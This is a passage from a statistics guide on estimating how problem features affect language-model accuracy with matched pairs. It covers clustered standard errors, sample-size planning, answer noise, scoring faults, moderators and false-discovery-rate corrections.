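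Miller asks researchers to publish the paired standard error and the correlation between the two sets of scores. For correct-or-incorrect results, publishing the four counts is simpler, and readers can calculate both measures from them. Kotawala prints the discordant counts for each close comparison, so readers can check the HellaSwag result.

### Pairs that share a template

The calculations so far treat the 500 pairs as independent. Suppose the evaluator wrote 50 templates and made ten pairs from each by changing the names and numbers. If one template has an especially confusing inconsistent sentence, all ten of its pairs are likely to show a large effect, so they provide less information than ten pairs from different templates. Statisticians call a group of related pairs like this a *cluster*.

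Matching removes part of this problem, because a template that is hard in both wordings lowers both accuracies without changing the difference between them. The standard error is too small only if the *effect* of the feature varies between templates.

The corrected formula, which Miller gives for paired differences, works with one total per template. For each template, add up the differences D of its pairs and subtract the total it would have if its effect were exactly average. Square the result, add the squares for all templates, take the square root, and divide by the number of pairs. In the example, the average effect is 0.1, so a template with ten pairs would have a total of 1. Suppose the 80 and 30 discordant pairs are spread over the templates as follows:

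| Number of templates | Total of D in each | Deviation from 1 | Sum of squared deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 5 | 250 |
| 30 | 0 | −1 | 30 |
| 10 | −1 | −2 | 40 |
| 50 | | | 320 |

The clustered standard error is √320/500 = 0.036, or 3.6 points, and the interval now runs from about 3 to 17 points instead of 6 to 14. The estimate is still 10 points, but it is only as precise as one from about 164 independent pairs. The table shows that the whole effect comes from ten templates, and the evaluator should read those templates before drawing any conclusion about wording.

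Even weak similarity within clusters matters when the clusters are large. Kotawala uses the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering increases the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the average number of pairs per cluster, and ICC is the intra-cluster correlation, which measures how similar the differences within a cluster are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than differences from separate clusters and 1 if they are identical. Bao and Srikumar (2026), in *The Machine's Internal Clock*, tested whether language models share human illusions about time, using 6,684 pairs of short stories from 115 templates. They warn that the effective sample size is smaller than the number of pairs. With about 58 pairs per template, an ICC of only 0.05 would give a design effect of 3.9, so the 6,684 pairs would be equivalent to about 1,700 independent ones. In one of Kotawala's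 comparisons, between two models on MMLU-Pro, an ICC of only 0.036 made the standard error more than five times as large, because the benchmark has only 14 subjects with about 859 questions each.

Whether to make the correction depends on the item population. If the population is whatever the generator produces, and the generator picks a template at random for every pair, the pairs are independent draws and the simple standard error is correct. It describes how the estimate would vary with new pairs from the same list of templates. An evaluator who wants to draw conclusions about inconsistent wording in general has to treat the templates as a sample of the many sentences people could have written, and should use the clustered standard error. Psychologists call treating a particular set of sentences as if it were the whole language the *language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. *The Importance of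 Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) describes it as a risk for evaluations of language models too.

### Resampling whole templates

The bootstrap can also account for clusters. The program draws 50 templates with replacement, rather than 500 individual pairs, and keeps all ten pairs from each template drawn. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) describes this procedure for a test in which many items come from the same 29 tasks. The researchers first averaged the paired differences within each item, then resampled whole tasks 20,000 times.

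The resampled unit should be the largest one that the pairs share. For Cui and colleagues' 192 edited questions, that would be the 50 original questions. If the program fits a regression to each new sample, it must also give each copy of a template its own label, as *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) points out. Otherwise, a template drawn twice would count as one large cluster.

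Correcting for clustering widens confidence intervals much more on some data sets than on others. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark for research ideas, used 1,200 comparisons in 200 groups of six. Resampling the groups instead of the individual comparisons made the confidence intervals 11% to 27% wider and never changed the ranking of the models. Miller found larger differences for single models' scores. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the simple one.

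Both methods become unreliable with few clusters. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* had only 20 items, each with 84 responses. For one effect on harmful responses, the regression gave a p-value of 0.025 and the bootstrap gave 0.18, although the effect had the same direction in 99.5% of the bootstrap samples. Some samples contained hardly any harmful responses, which made their standard errors unstable. The researchers relied on the regression's p-value. With so few items, it would be safer to call the direction fairly clear and the strength of the evidence uncertain.

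### How the choice of test changed a well-known result

A dispute about *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) shows how much these choices can matter. The researchers turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and made 50 new versions of each with different names and numbers, giving 50 new sets of 100 questions. Most models scored lower on the new sets than on the original questions. The researchers tested this drop with a one-sample t-test, which compares the 50 new scores with the original score as if the original score were known exactly. The drop was significant for nearly every model.

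But the original score is also subject to chance. If new names and numbers made no difference, the original questions would be one more set like the other 50, and their score would vary as much as those scores do. Suppose the 50 scores have a standard deviation of 3 points. An original score 1 point above their average would not be unusual. The one-sample test would still give a significant result, because it divides the 1 point by 3/√50 = 0.42, which gives 2.4.

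Długosz and colleagues reran 20 of the models and analyzed the answers with a logistic regression in which each template had its own difficulty. They fitted it to 2,000 samples of whole templates. The change in accuracy was significant for only 8 of the 20 models, even before correcting for the number of models tested. *GSM-Symbolic* mentions an earlier criticism of the t-test but responds that extensive statistical testing would add little to its main focus. That is hard to accept, because the paper's main evidence is a difference in accuracy, and for 12 of the 20 rerun models that difference could be due to chance.

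## Planning the run: pairs, repeated answers and scoring

An evaluator can also use the standard error before the run to work out how many pairs to generate. To do this, the evaluator must choose the smallest effect worth detecting, the significance level (the risk of a false alarm when there is no effect) and the *power* (the probability of a significant result when the effect has the chosen size). Researchers usually set the significance level to 5% and the power to 80%.

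### The number of pairs

The required number of pairs is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (d − δ²)/δ²

where δ is the effect, d is the expected share of discordant pairs, and d − δ² is the paired variance of D. For 5% significance z₁ is 1.96, and for 80% power z₂ is 0.84, so the squared sum is 7.85. Here are two cases:

- An effect of 10 points with 22% discordant pairs needs 7.85 × 0.21/0.01, or about 165 pairs.
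- An effect of 3 points with 10% discordant pairs needs 7.85 × 0.0991/0.0009, or about 860 pairs.

The formula includes z₂ because estimates vary around the true effect. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all runs would fail to detect it. Kotawala makes this point about the comparison of Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B on HellaSwag, which had a p-value of 0.049. Detecting a difference of that size 80% of the time would take about twice as many questions.

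The formula also gives the effect size that a fixed number of pairs can detect. With 500 pairs, as in Opedal and colleagues' tests, there is 80% power to detect an effect of 5.8 points if 22% of pairs are discordant, and 3.9 points if 10% are. Kotawala checked the formula on three real comparisons between models by drawing 1,000 samples of the recommended size for each. McNemar's test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of the samples.

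If pairs share templates, the evaluator has to multiply n by the design effect. In the earlier example with 50 templates, 500 pairs were equivalent to about 164 independent ones, so a plan that calls for 165 independent pairs would need about 500.

The evaluator should also fix n in advance. Someone who checks the p-value after every batch and stops at the first significant result will get too many false alarms. Some tests allow continuous checking but need more data. For Kotawala's comparisons on MMLU-Pro, the required n was 2.15 times as large.

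### A shortcut that gives half the number

Many sample-size calculators take two accuracies and return the number of items needed in each of two separate groups. Researchers may be tempted to adapt this number to pairs by multiplying it by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two results in a pair.

Kotawala shows that multiplying a sample-size formula's result by one minus the correlation can give half the required number of pairs. For accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30, the correct number is 1,028 pairs. One formula gives 736, which becomes 515 after multiplying by 0.7. That formula includes the variance of only one result, but the difference within a pair depends on two results, and both vary. With 515 pairs, the power would be about 51% instead of 80%.

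Kotawala attributes the figure of 736 to Cohen's 1988 textbook on power analysis, the program G\*Power and the R package pwr. The figure may depend on which function the user picks, because pwr's function for two independent groups includes both variances and returns about 1,470. Multiplying 1,470 by 0.7 gives nearly the right answer, but it is easier to use the formula above, which needs only the effect and the discordant share.

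### The pilot

The evaluator can't know the share of discordant pairs before running the model, so they need a pilot of perhaps 100 pairs. If 22 of those are discordant, the true share is probably between 14% and 30%. Planning for 30% instead of 22% would raise the number of pairs needed to detect a 10-point effect from 165 to about 230.

The pilot gives a poor estimate of the effect itself. With 100 pairs and 22% discordance, the standard error is 4.6 points, so a true effect of 3 points could easily produce an observed effect of 10. The evaluator should therefore set δ to the smallest effect that would matter.

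A pilot also shows whether the problems are too hard or too easy. When Llama2-7B had to answer directly, it solved only 9.6% of Opedal and colleagues' consistent problems, so inconsistent wording could not have lowered its accuracy by more than 9.6 points. Accuracy near 100% is now the more common concern, because current models answer most grade-school problems correctly.

The number of pairs needed also depends on item difficulty. In the earlier odds-ratio example, the effect was 23 points on items that the model solved half the time with inconsistent wording, but only 3 points on items it solved 95% of the time with that wording. A test with only the harder items would need about 70 pairs, while a test with only the easier items would need about 560.

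To lower accuracy, the evaluator can change the generator's settings, for example by adding steps or using larger numbers. The CATE then applies to these harder problems. Selecting individual items by the model's answers is much riskier. An evaluator who kept only pairs whose consistently worded version the model solved would start from 100% accuracy on that version, and any mistake on the other version would look like an effect of the feature.

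### Item noise and answer noise

An estimate depends partly on chance, both in which pairs the generator produces and in how the model answers them. Wang calls these two sources data noise and prediction noise; we call them item noise and answer noise.

If the model answers every item k times, the variance of the estimated CATE is

(V_item + V_answer/k)/n

V_item is the variance across pairs of the true effect, p(x) − p(x′). V_answer is the variance from randomness in the two answers, p(x)(1 − p(x)) + p(x′)(1 − p(x′)), averaged over pairs.

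Wang measured both kinds of noise in comparisons between models. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the standard error from item noise was typically less than half the standard error from answer noise. For two versions of a coding model compared during training, it was about a sixth as large. Answer noise may matter just as much when one model answers two versions of a problem, but Wang's data don't show this, so the evaluator has to measure it.

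Two answers per item are enough for a pilot estimate. V_answer is half the sum of two shares, the share of consistent items on which exactly one of the model's two answers is correct and the same share for inconsistent items. If these are 16% and 18%, V_answer is 0.17. V_item is the variance of the paired differences, calculated after averaging the two answers to each item, minus V_answer/2. If that variance is 0.125, V_item is 0.125 − 0.085 = 0.04.

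Without this subtraction, the estimate of item noise would be three times too large, and a larger pilot wouldn't fix that. When Wang left out the correction on MATH500, with five answers per question, the typical error was 70% even with 2,000 resampled questions.

### New pairs or repeated answers

With these values, an evaluator who can afford 1,000 model calls has the following options:

| Answers per item | Pairs | Standard error |
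|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 2.05 points |
| 2 | 250 | 2.24 points |
| 5 | 100 | 2.72 points |
| 10 | 50 | 3.38 points |

When new pairs take no extra effort to make, adding pairs is always better than repeating answers. Repeating answers reduces only the noise from variation between answers to the same item, while adding pairs also reduces the noise from variation between items. For a fixed number of calls, n × k is constant, so the variance is proportional to k × V_item + V_answer, which grows with k.

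The balance changes when people have to write or check every pair. If preparing a pair costs as much as c model calls, the best number of answers is about

k = √(c × V_answer/(2 × V_item))

In this example, if a pair costs as much as 50 calls, it is worth collecting about ten answers per item. A generated pair usually costs less than one call, in which case one answer per item is best.

Repeated answers also help when no more items exist. In Miller's example with 198 questions, raising the number of answers per question from 1 to 10 lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Even unlimited answers would lower it only to 6.6, because the item noise remains. Answers to the same item form a cluster, so the evaluator must average them for each item before calculating the standard error.

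For a fixed set of items, the evaluator can repeat some items more often than others. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) estimated the average score over 880 programming tasks with five planned runs each, assuming they could do only 1,100 runs. They ran every task once and a random 220 tasks a second time, then used the disagreements between runs to calculate the confidence interval. The interval was narrower on average than with runs chosen entirely at random in 15 of 16 configurations, and the median reduction over all 16 was 30.6%. The interval covers only those 880 tasks, so it leaves out item noise.

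*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a method that stops repeating an item once its estimate is precise or stable enough. In a test with 200 items and ten planned answers each, the method removed 57% to 97% of those answers across nine settings and led to equivalent overall conclusions. Ten answers for every item are therefore often unnecessary, even when the items are fixed.

Repeated answers are still necessary for questions about single items, where the result of one run is partly luck.

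### Sharing the random draws

Some answer noise arises because one item in a pair gets a lucky draw and the other an unlucky one. *Coupled sampling* gives both items the same draws. One common way to choose the next token is to draw a random number for every possible token, add it to the logarithm of that token's probability, and take the token with the highest total. Coupled sampling reuses the same random numbers for the second item, usually by setting the same random seed. Researchers have long used this technique in simulation, where they call it common random numbers (*Scoring What Matters*, 2026).

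Suppose a model answers a true/false question correctly with probability 0.8 in one version and 0.7 in the other. With separate draws, exactly one answer is right in 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 38% of runs. With shared draws, every draw that gives a correct answer in the harder version also gives one in the easier version, so the results differ in only 10% of runs. The effect is 10 points either way, but if all pairs were like this, the evaluator would need about 70 pairs with shared draws instead of 290.

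*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) used shared draws to compare different models on the same questions. It shows that sharing draws lowers the variance of the difference between two models' scores by twice the covariance of those scores. On college computer science questions, sharing draws reduced the number of samples needed to compare two small Llama models by 40%. The reduction reached 75% for more similar models and was almost zero for very different ones.

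The same algebra applies to one model and two versions of a problem, but sharing seeds may help little when solutions are long. Once one solution contains an extra word, every later random draw applies to different words in the two texts. An evaluator can check whether sharing helps by running the pilot once with shared seeds and once with separate seeds, then comparing the shares of discordant pairs. Each pair should have its own seed so that the pairs stay independent. Sharing seeds requires an open model or a provider that lets users control the seed.

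If the whole answer is a single token, Miller recommends using the model's probability for the correct token as the score instead of sampling answers. This removes the answer noise.

### Scoring faults that look like effects

A model can also lose points for reasons other than a wrong solution. If that happens more often on one version, the results show an effect even if the feature doesn't make the problem harder to solve. The easiest protection is to count each kind of failure separately. Suppose the 500 pairs with accuracies of 76% and 66% had these results:

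| Result | Consistent | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 380 | 330 |
| Wrong number | 112 | 126 |
| No number found | 3 | 9 |
| Cut off at the output limit | 4 | 33 |
| Refused | 1 | 2 |

The model solved 50 fewer inconsistent items, but 29 of the 50 additional failures were responses that reached the output limit. If a higher limit had made all the cut-off responses correct, the effect would have been 4.2 points instead of 10.

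**Output limits.** *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026) describes an accuracy gap caused entirely by a limit on output length. The researchers tested models on logic problems with familiar operators, such as XOR, and with invented ones. With a limit of 256 tokens, GPT-4o solved 98% of the XOR problems but only 44% of the problems with ZENT, an invented operator. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, it solved all of the ZENT problems. The model wrote longer answers when the operator was new, and the 256-token limit cut them off.

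Researchers can check whether the limit on response length affects the two versions differently by recording why each response ended and comparing the share of truncated responses. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) recommends a limit that truncates fewer than 5% of responses, but this is too lenient for measuring small effects. If the limit truncates 5% of responses on one version and 1% on the other, and the model would have solved 90% of the truncated items, the limit alone creates a 3.6-point difference in accuracy.

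The evaluator can choose a token limit by raising it during the pilot until accuracy stops changing. In a test reported in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), accuracy was 51.6% with 256 tokens and 92.0% with 512, and doubling the limit again added only 1.1 points. After changing the limit, the evaluator should rerun all pairs, because with random sampling, rerunning only the truncated responses would give the model a second attempt at only those items.

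**Answer extraction.** A program usually has to find the final answer in the response. Opedal and colleagues took the first number in the output as the answer. For chain-of-thought prompting, they first asked the model to state its final answer after the reasoning. Without that step, the rule would extract 23 instead of 17 from "Clara has 23 brushes, so Hugo has 17". If one wording made the model restate Clara's total more often, more correct answers to that version would be marked wrong.

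Such rules can change which model looks better. In the technical report *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), pattern matching ranked Gemma-3-27B above Qwen-3-32B on MMLU, but human graders ranked Qwen higher. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) found that asking the model to state its answer again, much as Opedal and colleagues did, worked better than handwritten rules.

The best way to check the scoring program is to read responses. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports a manual review of 500 responses, in which the program extracted an answer from 98.7% and had a false positive rate of 0.9%. The evaluator should start with the discordant pairs, since these determine the estimate, and then read a sample of the other pairs to find differences that the program missed. Whoever reads the responses shouldn't know which version of the item each one answers.

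That study excluded responses without a usable answer. This is risky with matched pairs, because one missing answer removes the whole pair, and the missing answers may come mostly from the harder version. Counting missing answers as incorrect, as in the template for the effect, keeps every pair.

Models rarely refuse a subtraction problem about brushes, but they may refuse or ask for clarification when a feature introduces medicines, weapons or an ambiguous sentence. The evaluator should count the responses that don't attempt a solution in each version and compare the totals. If the totals differ, a second set of pairs with harmless objects can show whether the effect remains when the model attempts every item. A company that wants to know how many customers get a correct answer may consider refusals part of the effect, so both results are worth reporting.

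**Grader errors.** A program can compare numbers with the answer key, but longer answers often need a language model as the grader. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that a grader's errors cancel in a comparison if they are the same on both sides. When answers are scored as correct or incorrect, equal error rates can't create an effect, but they shrink a real one. If the grader rejects 5% of correct answers and accepts 1% of wrong ones in both versions, the measured effect is 94% of the true one. Unequal error rates can create an effect, so a person should grade perhaps 100 responses to each version and check whether the grader's error rates differ.

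Kaplan also recommends a null test, which compares two independent samples from the same model and should find no difference. An evaluator can do this by sending the consistent item twice and labeling one copy "inconsistent". The test detects mistakes in the code and shows how much results differ by chance. It can't detect a fault that depends on the wording, because the copies are identical.

### Greedy output, sampled output and reasoning budgets

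Using temperature 0 (greedy output) removes the variation between repeated answers, but it doesn't necessarily make the estimate more precise. In one of Miller's examples, a model's probability of answering a true/false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. With sampling, the item variance is 1/12 and the answer variance is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature 0, the answer variance disappears, but the item variance rises to 1/4. A single answer per question is therefore as noisy as before, and repeats no longer reduce the noise.

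Wang found a similar pattern on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Answer noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and item noise was larger at 0.2, but the total noise was about the same. Greedy decoding is still a good choice when repeating a study that used it. Even then, the evaluator should send some prompts twice, because the same prompt can produce different text on servers that process many requests together.

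Reasoning models, which write a long hidden or visible solution before the answer, also have a setting for how much they may reason. Kaplan found that after training on data that was up to three-quarters harmful medical advice, Qwen3.5-9B gave answers indistinguishable from those of a model trained on correct advice, as long as it reasoned first. With reasoning switched off, its answers became steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Kaplan tested attitudes, not arithmetic, but a feature's effect on accuracy could also depend on the reasoning setting.

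Reasoning and answer often share one output limit, so a long solution can leave no room for the answer. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) reports that on GSM8K, a model was right on 99.0% of the questions it finished within a 512-token limit and 31.8% of those it didn't. Some of this gap probably arises because harder questions need longer solutions, but *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that a model scores zero if it never reaches its answer line, however good its reasoning was.

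Raising the token limit doesn't always prevent truncation. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that most of a small model's responses that exceeded 32,000 tokens also exceeded 64,000. If doubling the limit barely changes the truncation rate, the evaluator can count the truncated responses as incorrect and report how many there were for each version. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) has a useful table for this, which lists the answer rate and truncation rate of every condition side by side. On one set of competition problems, 9.2% of an 8-billion-parameter model's responses were truncated with reasoning on and 6.8% with it off.

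Both items in a pair therefore also need the same reasoning setting and output limit. The evaluator should record these along with the model version, prompt, temperature and date, and send the two items at nearly the same time, in random order, in case the provider updates the model. Saving the number of tokens in each response is also useful because it shows whether one version makes the model reason for longer.

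## Comparing effects across problem types, models and prompts

A feature's effect can differ greatly between kinds of problem. In the earlier example, inconsistent wording lowered accuracy by 5 points on one-step problems and by 40 on five-step ones. A property that the size of the effect depends on is called a *moderator*. It can be a property of the items (the number of steps), the model (its size or training) or the prompt (whether it asks for written reasoning).

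To test a moderator, the evaluator divides the pairs into groups, or *strata*, before the run, estimates the effect in each stratum, and then tests the difference between the estimates. It is tempting to skip the last step. Suppose the 500 pairs with 80 and 30 discordant results consist of 400 short problems and 100 long ones:

| Problems | Pairs | Only consistent right | Only inconsistent right | Effect | Standard error | p-value |
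|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 400 | 63 | 21 | 10.5 points | 2.2 | <0.001 |
| Long | 100 | 17 | 9 | 8.0 points | 5.0 | 0.11 |

The effect is significant for short problems but not for long ones, mainly because the estimate for long problems comes from only 100 pairs. The two estimates differ by just 2.5 points. The standard error of the difference is √(2.2² + 5.0²) = 5.5 points, so its 95% interval runs from about −8 to 13 points. The effect on long problems could be much smaller than on short ones, or larger, so these results don't show that wording matters only in short problems.

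Readers can make the same mistake with published tables. With chain-of-thought prompting, Opedal and colleagues report that comparison problems lowered accuracy by 5.2 points for Llama2-7B (p = 0.009) and by 3.6 points for Mixtral 8x7B (p = 0.206). Because both models answered the same pairs, the right test is to subtract one model's D from the other's within each pair and treat the result like any other paired difference. This requires the raw results, but the p-values imply standard errors of about 2.0 and 2.8 points. With those standard errors, the 1.6-point difference between the models' effects would not be significant however strongly their results were correlated.

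Differences between effects also take many more pairs to detect. With two strata of equal size, the difference between their effects has about twice the standard error of the overall effect. In the earlier plan, 165 pairs were enough to detect an effect of 10 points. Detecting a 10-point difference between the effects in two strata would take about 660 pairs, and a 5-point difference about 2,640.

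### Effects by number of steps

In the January 2024 first version of their paper, Opedal and colleagues broke down the effect of comparison problems by the number of steps. With chain-of-thought prompting, the effect grew with the number of steps in instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow instructions, and shrank in base models, which are not. They saw no consistent difference of this kind for wording or carries.

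One reading is that the two kinds of model handle comparisons differently. But errors that simply add up over the steps could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model solves a problem only if it gets every step right, and each step succeeds or fails independently. In this invented example, a comparison is 10 points harder than a transfer at every step, for a strong model and a weak one alike:

| Steps | Strong model: transfer | Strong model: comparison | Effect | Weak model: transfer | Weak model: comparison | Effect |
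|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% | 88.0% | 10.0 points | 50.0% | 40.0% | 10.0 points |
| 3 | 94.1% | 68.1% | 26.0 points | 12.5% | 6.4% | 6.1 points |
| 5 | 90.4% | 52.8% | 37.6 points | 3.1% | 1.0% | 2.1 points |

As problems get longer, the effect grows for the strong model, because each extra comparison is another chance to fail, but shrinks for the weak model, which fails nearly all long problems. Most of the instruction-tuned models were much more accurate than their base versions, so the difference in accuracy could explain at least part of the result.

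The assumption that errors are independent is plausible. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested it on long additions with exactly 15 "close carries", a kind of carry that occurs in about a fifth of columns. It compared models' errors with a series of coin flips, one per close carry. Some models fit this pattern well, but several others were less likely to fail at the last close carry. For word problems, an evaluator could check the assumption by converting accuracy into a success rate per step (for three steps, the cube root of the accuracy) and seeing whether that rate stays constant.

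The curves are also noisy. With five equally common lengths, each length has about 100 pairs, so each point on a curve has a standard error of roughly 5 percentage points.

### Strata that change the meaning of the comparison

Even a real difference between strata may not be caused by the feature. In the wording test, for example, the effect of the word "fewer" cancels out only in the average over addition and subtraction problems. If "fewer" lowers a model's accuracy by 4 points and inconsistent wording lowers it by another 10, the measured effect of inconsistent wording is 10 − 4 = 6 points in subtraction problems and 10 + 4 = 14 points in addition problems. An evaluator who split the results by operation might wrongly conclude that consistency matters more in addition.

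*Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) compares how much models benefit from source problems that share the target problem's approach and from ones that share its topic. Sharing the approach was better by 12.0 and 19.5 points when the target required an invariant (a quantity that stays the same throughout), but only by 5.6 and 6.2 points when it required double counting. The researchers note that the invariant sources may simply be better material. Those sources share the approach of invariant targets but only the topic of double-counting targets, so an advantage of about 5 points for them would account for nearly all of the gap between the two target types. The researchers therefore rely on the overall average and don't claim that invariant reasoning transfers better.

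### Varying two features at once

A *factorial design* uses every combination of the values of two features. It can separate the wording of a comparison from the order of the names, which change together in the original pairs. Each problem then has four versions, shown here with two invented sets of results:

| Sentence | Wording | First name | Accuracy, case A | Accuracy, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
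| Hugo has 6 fewer brushes than Clara. | consistent | Hugo | 76% | 76% |
| Compared with Clara, Hugo has 6 fewer brushes. | consistent | Clara | 72% | 76% |
| Compared with Hugo, Clara has 6 more brushes. | inconsistent | Hugo | 70% | 76% |
| Clara has 6 more brushes than Hugo. | inconsistent | Clara | 66% | 66% |

The original pairs contain only the top and bottom sentences, which differ by 10 points in both cases. In case A, inconsistent wording costs 6 points and naming Clara first costs 4, and neither cost depends on the other feature. In case B, inconsistent wording costs nothing if Hugo comes first and 10 points if Clara does. This is an *interaction*, which means that the effect of one feature depends on the value of the other. Its size is the difference between the two effects:

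(76 − 66) − (76 − 76) = 10 points

The evaluator calculates the same expression for each problem from its four results, and gets the standard error from the variation between problems.

The prompt can be one of the two factors. When Llama2-13B Chat answered directly, it solved 16.4% of Opedal and colleagues' consistent problems and 11.8% of the inconsistent ones. With chain-of-thought prompting, it solved 67.0% and 28.6%. The effect of wording rose from 4.6 to 38.4 points, an interaction of 33.8 points. Opedal and colleagues found this pattern in most models and describe it as chain-of-thought prompting magnifying the bias. The same interaction can be described less alarmingly as written reasoning helping less on inconsistent problems, where it raised accuracy by 16.8 points, than on consistent ones, where it raised accuracy by 50.6.

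The wording effect was larger with chain-of-thought prompting in 10 of the 11 models tested both ways, but in GPT-3.5 Turbo it fell from 9.4 to 1.4 points. *More or Less Wrong* (2025), a study of word problems that varied both the framing of a comparison and references to gender or race, reports that chain-of-thought prompting weakened the framing effect without eliminating it. That study measured whether models leaned towards answering "more", "less" or "equal", so its result doesn't contradict the first, but it suggests that chain-of-thought prompting may not always have the same influence.

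Larger designs have too many combinations to interpret one by one, so a single planned comparison can answer a question better than separate tests of each combination. Weerasekara and colleagues crossed nine biases in the user's message with nine biases in the model's decisions, which gives 81 combinations. They tested whether users pass on their own particular bias by comparing the 9 combinations where the two biases matched with the 72 where they didn't. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average content effect was −0.020 for the matching combinations and −0.026 for the others (p = 0.79), and the other models gave similar null results. Each of the model's biases makes up a ninth of both groups, so a bias that is easy to induce in general can't create a difference between them.

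### Regression models for moderators

Strata work less well for a moderator with many values, or for several moderators at once. Regression can handle both. The simplest version predicts the difference in correctness within each pair:

D = α + β × (steps − 3) + error

Here α is the predicted effect at three steps and β is the change in the effect per additional step. If the effects at one to five steps are 5, 10, 15, 20 and 40 points, with the same number of pairs at each length, then α is 18 points and β is 8. The line predicts 34 points at five steps instead of 40 and doesn't show the sudden jump after four steps, so the evaluator should also look at the effect at each length. If pairs share templates, the standard errors need the usual correction.

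A logistic regression predicts each answer instead of each difference:

log-odds of a correct answer = θ + bᵢ + βx + δM + γxM

Here θ is the model's general level, bᵢ is the easiness of problem i, x is 1 or 0 for the feature, M is the moderator, and γ is the interaction. Długosz and colleagues' reanalysis of *GSM-Symbolic* used a similar statistical model. Because γ is in log-odds, it can be zero even when the effect in percentage points differs between easy and hard problems.

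Effects can also vary between items for reasons that no listed moderator captures. Gilbert, Himmelsbach and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Item-Level Outcome Data*, deal with this by giving each item its own treatment effect. Their method comes from item response theory, the statistics of educational tests, and they applied it to 75 datasets from 48 randomized trials with people. For matched pairs, with language models in place of the people and templates in place of the test questions, the equation becomes

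log-odds of a correct answer = θⱼ + bᵢ + (β + ζᵢ)x

where θⱼ is the ability of model j, β is the average effect, and ζᵢ is the extra effect for template i. The analysis treats the ζᵢ as random draws and estimates their standard deviation, σ. If consistent wording raises the log-odds by 0.98 on average, which multiplies the odds by 2.67, and σ is 0.5, then 95% of templates have effects between 0 and 1.96. For some templates the wording makes no difference, and for others it multiplies the odds by 7. An evaluator who writes a new template should expect an effect somewhere in that range, even if the average is very precise.

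Calculating a separate effect for each template would exaggerate how much the effect varies between templates, because chance differences would be counted as real. Gilbert and colleagues also estimate the correlation between an item's easiness and its treatment effect, since ignoring it can create false interactions. For example, if a feature matters only in difficult templates, a weak model that fails those templates with or without the feature shows no effect, while a strong model shows a large one. An analysis that leaves out the correlation could attribute this difference to the models.

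The method needs several pairs per template, or several models, to separate ζᵢ from noise. It also needs some adaptation, because in nearly all trials each person is either treated or not, whereas a language model answers every item both with and without the feature. Gilbert and colleagues describe designs where the treatment varies within a person as a promising area for future research.

### Claims about kinds of model

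Opedal and colleagues observe that, with chain-of-thought prompting, instruction-tuned models overall had larger effects than base models. The average effect of wording was 26.0 points in the five instruction-tuned models that have a base version in the study, and 17.6 in those base versions. The five differences were 17.8, 16.8, 5.2, 8.6 and −6.4 points. Their average is 8.4, with a standard error of 4.4 and a p-value of about 0.13. The 500 pairs per model make each difference fairly precise, but the comparison includes only five instruction-tuned models. The data support the claim for most of these five, but they are weak evidence about instruction tuning in general.

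### Many tests at once

Each additional stratum, model or prompt adds a test that can be significant by chance. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) notes that 60 tests at the 5% level produce about 3 false positives even if no effect exists. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. This limits the risk of even one false positive but misses many real effects.

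Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) proposed limiting the *false discovery rate* instead, which is the expected share of false positives among the significant results. They argued that one error matters less when there are many discoveries. Their procedure for m tests and a chosen rate q is as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the p-value at rank i the limit i × q/m.
3. Find the highest rank whose p-value is no larger than its limit.
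4. Call that result and all those ranked before it significant.

Opedal and colleagues used this procedure and treated all tests of the same feature as one *family*. They ran 23 carry tests, and the eight smallest p-values in their table are below. A positive effect means that accuracy is lower when a problem involves carries.

| Rank | Model and prompt | Effect | p-value | Limit at 5% | Limit at 10% |
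|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Llama2-7B, chain of thought | −5.6 points | 0.006 | 0.0022 | 0.0043 |
| 2 | Llama2-7B, direct | +4.8 points | 0.009 | 0.0043 | 0.0087 |
| 3 | Llama2-7B Chat, direct | +7.0 points | 0.012 | 0.0065 | 0.0130 |
| 4 | Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, chain of thought | +2.4 points | 0.014 | 0.0087 | 0.0174 |
| 5 | Llama2-13B Chat, chain of thought | −4.8 points | 0.017 | 0.0109 | 0.0217 |
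| 6 | Llama2-13B Chat, direct | +6.0 points | 0.018 | 0.0130 | 0.0261 |
| 7 | Llama2-13B, direct | +5.0 points | 0.030 | 0.0152 | 0.0304 |
| 8 | Mixtral 8x7B, direct | +1.8 points | 0.117 | 0.0174 | 0.0348 |

At 5%, every p-value is above its limit, so no carry result is significant. At 10%, the seventh-ranked p-value is the last one within its limit, so the first seven results are all significant, even though the first two exceed their own limits. GPT-4 Turbo has no p-value, and leaving it out of the count changes neither outcome.

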